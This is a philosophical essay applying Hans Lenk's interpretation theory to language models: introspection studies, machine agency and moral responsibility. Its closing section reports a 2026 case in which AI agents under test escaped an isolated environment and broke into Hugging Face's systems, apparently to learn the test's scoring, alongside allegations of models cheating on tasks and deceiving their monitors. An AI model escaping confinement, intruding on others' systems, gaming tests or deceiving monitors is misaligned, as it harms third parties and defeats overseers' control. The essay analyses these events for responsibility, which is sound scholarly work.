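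The semantic gap cannot settle whether a machine can interpret, because it is a gap in our explanations and applies equally to brains. Nobody can derive from Anna's nerve cells that she means something by "bicycle", but we accept that she does because of how she uses the word with other speakers. It would be inconsistent to demand such a derivation only from machines.

### Schema games and the community

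Lenk, like Wittgenstein, treats use as a criterion of understanding. His schema games depend on other people who can check how someone applies a schema. He writes that interpreting means mastering a technique, which people acquire through practice and correction, including the drill that Wittgenstein called *Abrichten* (training). In *Philosophieren als kreatives Transzendieren* ("Philosophising as Creative Transcending"), Lenk (2023) gives the example of a teacher who writes a failing mark under a pupil's wrong calculation.

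Lenk says that all interpreting is fundamentally social, but his argument does not support so broad a claim. A baby can tell light from dark without anyone to check it. The social condition makes sense from IS3 upwards, where conventions begin, and this covers all use of language.

Language models learn from text that a community wrote, and developers then have people or other models grade their answers, which is close to what Wittgenstein meant by training. If a model writes that Ben owns a bicycle he has only borrowed, any competent speaker can correct it. Models also correct people, for example when they mark essays or review code.

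It is less clear that language models learn from being corrected the way members of a community do. A correction during a conversation usually leaves a model's weights unchanged. The model may take account of it for the rest of the conversation, or save a note for later, but its underlying habits change only if a developer trains it again, whereas a pupil can learn from a correction without the school's permission.

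### Interpreting one's own interpretations

Lenk regarded meta-interpretation as the mark of human beings. In *What Makes Human Beings Unique?* (2008), he rejects the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's definition of man as the animal that uses symbols, because apes use symbols too. One of his examples is Koko, a gorilla who had learned sign language. When an experimenter showed her a white handkerchief, she signed "red". The experimenter was about to give up when Koko picked a tiny red thread off the cloth and signed "red" three more times.

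In Lenk's view, apes do not use symbols to describe their own symbols. People do this when they write a grammar, and they can then write about the grammar, and so on without limit.

Lenk was not always so strict. In *Das Metastufenwesen ist das Metasprachenwesen* ("The Meta-Level Being Is the Meta-Language Being"), Lenk (2020) argues that higher levels require a metalanguage, a language for talking about language, but he allows a possible exception, within narrow limits, for the chimpanzee Washoe and the bonobo Kanzi. He also admits that people can keep moving to higher levels without limit only in theory, and that in practice they soon have trouble keeping the levels apart.

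Language models have a metalanguage. They can parse a sentence, compare two theories of grammar and criticise an essay on interpretation. But Lenk means beings that question *their own* interpretations, and a model may explain an ambiguous sentence as linguists do but process it differently. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

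Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for self-knowledge more systematically in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can measure which of two sentences it favours without asking it. The team measured this in 21 open models and also asked the models about the sentences directly. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The team found no evidence of this, which suggests the answers came from general knowledge of the language.

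Jack Lindsey had more success with another method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated context, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it hardly ever reported an injection when there was none. It could detect the injection before it had written anything connected with the concept, so it was not simply inferring the injection from its own words.

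In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity.

One success in five is a poor rate, and nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, but a model with no access to its internal states could not have done even this well. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, and newer models may do better. It is also doubtful that detecting a concept amounts to interpreting an interpretation, since it seems closer to noticing an itch than to asking whether Lenk's theory should have six levels.

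### How far the conditions are met

The best argument that language models meet the conditions is that Lenk describes interpretation by what it does, and his account of schemata does not require nerve cells. People do not meet the conditions perfectly either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. If people count as meta-interpreting beings despite such mistakes, Claude's false account of how it adds numbers does not rule Claude out.

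The best argument against the idea that machines can interpret is that in living beings the four abilities belong to a single life. Lenk compares the search for information to the way an animal constantly explores its surroundings for food, a mate or whatever else it needs, and he thinks knowing and acting cannot really be separated. If Anna mistakes a sale for a loan, she will wait in vain for her bicycle, whereas a language model that makes the same mistake loses nothing by it. Models that work as agents do explore and act, but mostly on tasks people give them.

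A weaker objection is based on Lenk's view that inventing new rules, including new standards of judgement, is essentially more than recombining old ones. But a language model can propose a new standard for judging poems, and Lenk himself says that a symbol may begin as one person's invention before the community adopts it.

The argument about needs is more serious, but Lenk defined interpreting only as forming, activating and applying schemata, without reference to needs. By that definition, language models interpret. They fall short of what he ascribes to human beings mainly because they have little insight into their own workings and corrections change them little.

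### What this means for machine consciousness

A model could meet all four conditions without being conscious, since Lenk's six levels do not distinguish conscious from unconscious schema activation. An aircraft's computer can monitor its own sensors and report a fault, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it conscious.

Failing the conditions would not show that a model lacks consciousness either. Lenk thinks primates are obviously conscious, although he denies that they interpret their own interpretations. So on his view, a being can have experiences without being able to reflect on them.

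Research on self-report matters more indirectly, because it affects how much weight a model's statements about itself deserve. Models learn from a vast number of human descriptions of pain and pleasure, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Developers can also train them to claim or deny feelings. If a model's reports turned out to depend reliably on its internal states, they would be better evidence about its experience than they are now. We might then learn which state the model's word "pain" refers to, but not whether that state hurts.

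## Action, agency and responsibility in machines

People don't settle whether machines feel anything before saying that a cash machine refused a card or that a chess program sacrificed its queen. Lenk's theory of action bears on what such sentences can mean, because under his theory human action also depends on interpretation.

### Actions as interpretive constructs

In *Acciones como constructos de interpretación* ("Actions as Interpretive Constructs"), Lenk (1991) argues that actions are basically interpretive constructs, not entities that exist by themselves. On this view, a bodily movement becomes an action when someone, often the person moving, interprets it using a schema with places for an aim and a meaning.

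In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), the computer ethicist Bernd Carsten Stahl describes a man who pushes an old woman off the pavement into the road. He may be getting her out of the way of a reckless skater, doing what she asked, or trying to kill her by pushing her in front of a lorry. Or a bird may have startled him and made his arm jerk. Stahl's point is that the moral quality of the push depends on the circumstances. The circumstances also determine which action it was. A film of the man's arm might look the same in all four cases, but the first three are a rescue, a favour and an attempted murder. The fourth is not an action proper, because the man had no aim and no alternative. It is a reflex, which belongs at IS1, the level that biology fixes.

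The rescue is a construct, but it still depends on what happened. If there was no skater, the man did not rescue her from one, whatever the bystanders believe. A purely physical theory of action describes how his arm moved but not what the push meant, while a purely linguistic theory studies descriptions of the action and leaves out the movement. Lenk therefore wants to include physical, semantic and mental elements in one account.

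If a human movement counts as an action only through interpretation, it seems that only convention could stop people from interpreting a machine's behaviour in the same way. Whether anything else could stop them depends on what they ascribe to the machine.

### Describing, explaining and blaming

When we say that a program sorted a list, we describe it as acting, and this description requires very little of the program. The computer scientist Johannes Busse points out in *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse* (1999) that "the computer is responsible" can be a sensible sentence although computers are not responsible persons. A falling stone can likewise be "responsible" for a hiker's death.

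Saying that a chess program gave up its queen in order to force checkmate explains the move by an intention. That explanation is wrong if the program would have made the same move with no checkmate in prospect.

Holding a system morally responsible means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* links moral responsibility to the voluntary actions of a person or a group. People often explain behaviour by intentions without assigning moral responsibility. For example, parents explain a two-year-old's tantrum by what she wants, but they do not hold her morally responsible for it.

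The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known theory of explanation by intentions. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can calculate what its circuits will do, work through its program, or assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance. He held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires. He thought the patterns that make the predictions succeed are real, so that attributing beliefs and desires to such a system is more than a convention.

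Lenk could accept much of Dennett's view as an account of how a schema proves its worth, but the two disagree about meaning. For Dennett, once predictions about a system succeed, there is no further question of whether the system *really* means anything. Lenk thinks the step from physical activity to meaning still needs an explanation.

Lenk and Dennett are closer on responsibility than one might expect. In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), an essay about the murderous computer in the film *2001*, Dennett held that a responsible being must have thoughts about its own and other people's thoughts. This resembles the meta-interpretation that Lenk believes distinguishes human beings, but Dennett saw no reason in principle why a computer could not do it.

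Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that whether a system is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the variables an observer takes into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. A program that learns to play noughts and crosses is an agent at the level of someone who watches only its games, because that person sees its way of playing change. It does not count as an agent at the level of a programmer who also sees the learning rule, because the program follows that one fixed rule throughout.

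This is similar to Lenk's view that one movement can be different actions under different descriptions. But Floridi and Sanders also call an agent *moral* if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. They would censure a harmful program by modifying, isolating or deleting it, though they distinguish this kind of accountability from full responsibility. For Lenk, a moral agent must be able to answer for what it has done, so causing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent.

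### Lenk's answer of 1989

When Lenk asked in 1989 whether information systems can be morally responsible, some computer experts were already saying that they can. Klaus Haefner had written in 1984 that individuals could no longer bear responsibility for complex systems and that this responsibility now lay with the systems. At a hearing of the German parliament, the president of a society for medical computer law called for "system responsibility" without explaining what it meant.

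In *Responsibility and Technology* (Lenk and Maring, 2002), Lenk and his Karlsruhe colleague Matthias Maring return to the question of whether computers can be morally responsible. They call the idea absurd because computers are "not moral beings" and information systems are not social beings. They also raise the possibility that attributing moral responsibility to computers is a category error, or a way of making sure that nobody is guilty. Lenk explains the latter worry in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts* (1998), where he argues that if responsibility lies only in the system, people can too easily escape it by claiming that "the system did it". Lenk and Maring admit that their thesis still needs to be worked out.

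They do have a detailed concept of responsibility, which they treat as a relation with six terms. Suppose Anna knew that the brakes on her bicycle were failing and sold it to Ben without telling him. The terms are then:

- the bearer of responsibility, Anna;
- what she is responsible for, hiding the defect;
- the person to whom she owes an answer, Ben;
- the authority that judges her, such as a court;
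- the standard it applies, such as the law of sale;
- the area of life concerned, here private sales.

This relation is a schema, and holding Anna responsible is an instance of it. Changing the terms changes the type of responsibility. If the standard is honesty and the judge is Anna's own conscience, her responsibility is moral rather than legal.

Lenk and Maring think that the types of responsibility also differ when several people are involved. Those who cause damage can divide the cost of compensation among themselves, but moral responsibility does not shrink as their number grows. Lenk and Maring illustrate this with a story about a village of wine-growers who agree to give their clergyman a barrel of wine. Each is supposed to pour in two litres of his best, but the clergyman finds that the barrel contains only water. Every wine-grower had poured in water and relied on the others to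 provide wine, and none of them is less to blame because the others did the same.

### Whether the denial follows from the theory

This schema does not determine what can be a bearer of responsibility. If responsibility is an interpretive construct, then nobody is responsible independently of all interpretation, but it does not follow that only human beings can be responsible. Lenk needs a further premise about persons to reach that conclusion. He states one in 1998, when he calls humans "the moral beings" and says that they differ from other creatures in their capacity to bear, acknowledge, consciously identify and accept responsibility.

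Calling machine responsibility a category error does not help Lenk, because categories are themselves schemata, and people can revise most of them. An interpretationist who wants to exclude computers from the class of responsible beings has to justify that boundary.

In *Technikbewertung* ("Technology Assessment"), Lenk and Maring (1996) write that moral responsibility does not depend directly on physical properties or biological criteria alone, so biology alone cannot be the reason machines are not responsible. They ascribe a form of moral responsibility to corporations. They argue that this depends on whether holding a company responsible influences how it behaves, not on whether the company is a person in some metaphysical sense. One of their cases is the American firm Manville, which in the 1930s knew that asbestos was making its workers ill and did not tell them. By the time the victims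 could take the firm to court, it had a new board, whose members were not personally to blame. Lenk and Maring suggest that the firm itself was still morally responsible.

They do not extend this argument to computers, and their distinction between primary and secondary action gives one reason why. When a board votes to close a factory, the members' votes are primary actions that together make up the company's decision, which is a secondary action. There would be no secondary action without the primary ones, and a computer has no members whose decisions make up its own.

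This is a real difference, but it leaves no place for today's AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent's choice of its next step does not consist of human decisions as a board's resolution does, so it is not a secondary action. It is also not a primary action if only persons can perform those. Lenk was writing about expert systems, which mostly applied rules that people had written for them. For current agents, he would have to say either that something other than a person can perform a primary action, or that the agents' steps are not actions at all, which on his theory is an interpretation that needs defending.

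The premise about persons is more convincing as a claim about abilities. To answer for something, one must understand the complaint, see one's own conduct as others describe it, and be able to change in response. This requires meta-interpretation and learning from correction, the two areas where language models fall furthest short. On this reading, Lenk's denial holds for current systems but not necessarily for all possible machines.

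His worry about excuses is reasonable, but it is only a reason not to shift responsibility from people to machines. It does not show that machines have no responsibility, because by Lenk and Maring's own account, adding another bearer would not reduce anyone else's moral responsibility. People might still use the machine as an excuse, much as each wine-grower relied on the others. So there is a good practical reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, even if doing so is consistent with the concept of responsibility.

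### Stahl's quasi-responsibility

In 2004, Stahl cited Lenk for the traditional view that machines cannot be responsible. Stahl himself thought that computers were not yet moral agents, because they process data without understanding what it means. A computer would be unable to identify which of the countless facts about an act such as a push matter morally. He therefore expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test, in which a judge discusses moral questions with a human and a computer and has to tell which is which.

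Language models have largely made this argument out of date. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, American adults rated GPT-4's moral judgements as better than those of human beings. They could still identify the computer more often than by chance, possibly because its answers were better.

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl, like Lenk, regards responsibility as a relation that people ascribe, but he focuses on its purpose. He argues that societies use it to bring about desirable results, mainly through sanctions that deter. The usual conditions for being responsible, such as knowledge, freedom, intention and emotion, matter because sanctions would not work without them. Stahl thinks that if ascribing something like responsibility to a computer has good social effects, we can do so without asking whether the computer meets these conditions. He calls this "quasi-responsibility".

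Stahl's example is the planning software of a large multinational corporation. It affects jobs and profits and is so complex that hardly anyone can trace its results to individual people. If the public holds the software quasi-responsible for some harm, people may stop using it, or a court may ban it, which Stahl compares to a death sentence. He grants that the consequences eventually reach managers, shareholders, developers and users. He sees an advantage in making sanctions possible even when nobody can say which individual is to blame.

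This reply to Lenk is stronger than it may seem, because Lenk and Maring defend corporate responsibility on much the same grounds. They consider public shaming a suitable way to influence companies when the law cannot constrain them. But shaming works on a company because the people who run it care about losing customers. Planning software does not care about anything, and Stahl himself says that computers cannot be punished because they have no fear. The threat of a ban deters only the people who make or use the software. Governments can ban a dangerous product without calling it quasi-responsible, as many did with lead paint.

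AI developers penalise models during training, which changes the models' behaviour. This is closer to adjusting a thermostat than to blaming someone, since it works whether or not the model understands what it did wrong. Stahl's proposal therefore avoids Lenk's denial rather than refuting it, by using a weaker concept that he openly marks with the prefix "quasi".

### California's suit against OpenAI

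In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and endangered it by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

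Both sides describe the agents as acting, and others have explained the agents' behaviour by their intentions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Such an explanation can be right or wrong, since an agent looking for answers would probably search in different places from one that wants to know the scoring method. It can also help anyone trying to prevent another attack. The agents' written reasoning is weaker evidence, because models do not always describe their own workings correctly.

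The state uses similar language. In a passage Boone quotes, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks", try to deceive the systems monitoring them and engage in "malicious" behaviour. "Malicious" goes further than METR's explanation supports, because malice is a wish to do harm, and the agents seem to have been trying to get information about their test. Bonta does not need the word for his case, because OpenAI is the only defendant.

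The agents' motives can explain the attack even if the company is liable for it. If a frightened dog bites a visitor, the dog's fear explains the bite, and the owner is still liable. In Lenk and Maring's schema, OpenAI is the bearer of responsibility, and it has to answer to the public for how it developed its models and what it said about them. The judging authority is the San Francisco Superior Court, which applies state law on public nuisance and unfair business practices. The suit concerns legal responsibility, so a verdict against OpenAI would not settle whether the agents are morally responsible.

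Lenk holds that nobody is morally responsible for what they did not and could not know, so OpenAI's moral responsibility depends partly on what it could have known. No one at OpenAI is said to have ordered the attack, but the state calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). How far this supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable depends on how many of those incidents happened before July.

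In the same 1998 essay, Lenk discusses the philosopher Paul Thompson's argument that exposing others to a risk is an action, and that someone can be responsible for it even if they never intended the harm. OpenAI's staff ran the test, though they did not break into Hugging Face themselves. One can describe running the test as evaluating a model or as putting other companies in danger, and the state's case rests on the second description. The state can win without anyone deciding whether the agents' break-in was an action in Lenk's full sense.

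Holding the company responsible would not settle who inside it was to blame. Lenk holds that responsibility grows with a person's power, influence and knowledge. An executive who knew of earlier escapes and approved the test would therefore bear more responsibility than an engineer who set up the computers, and neither could use the agents or the number of colleagues involved as an excuse.
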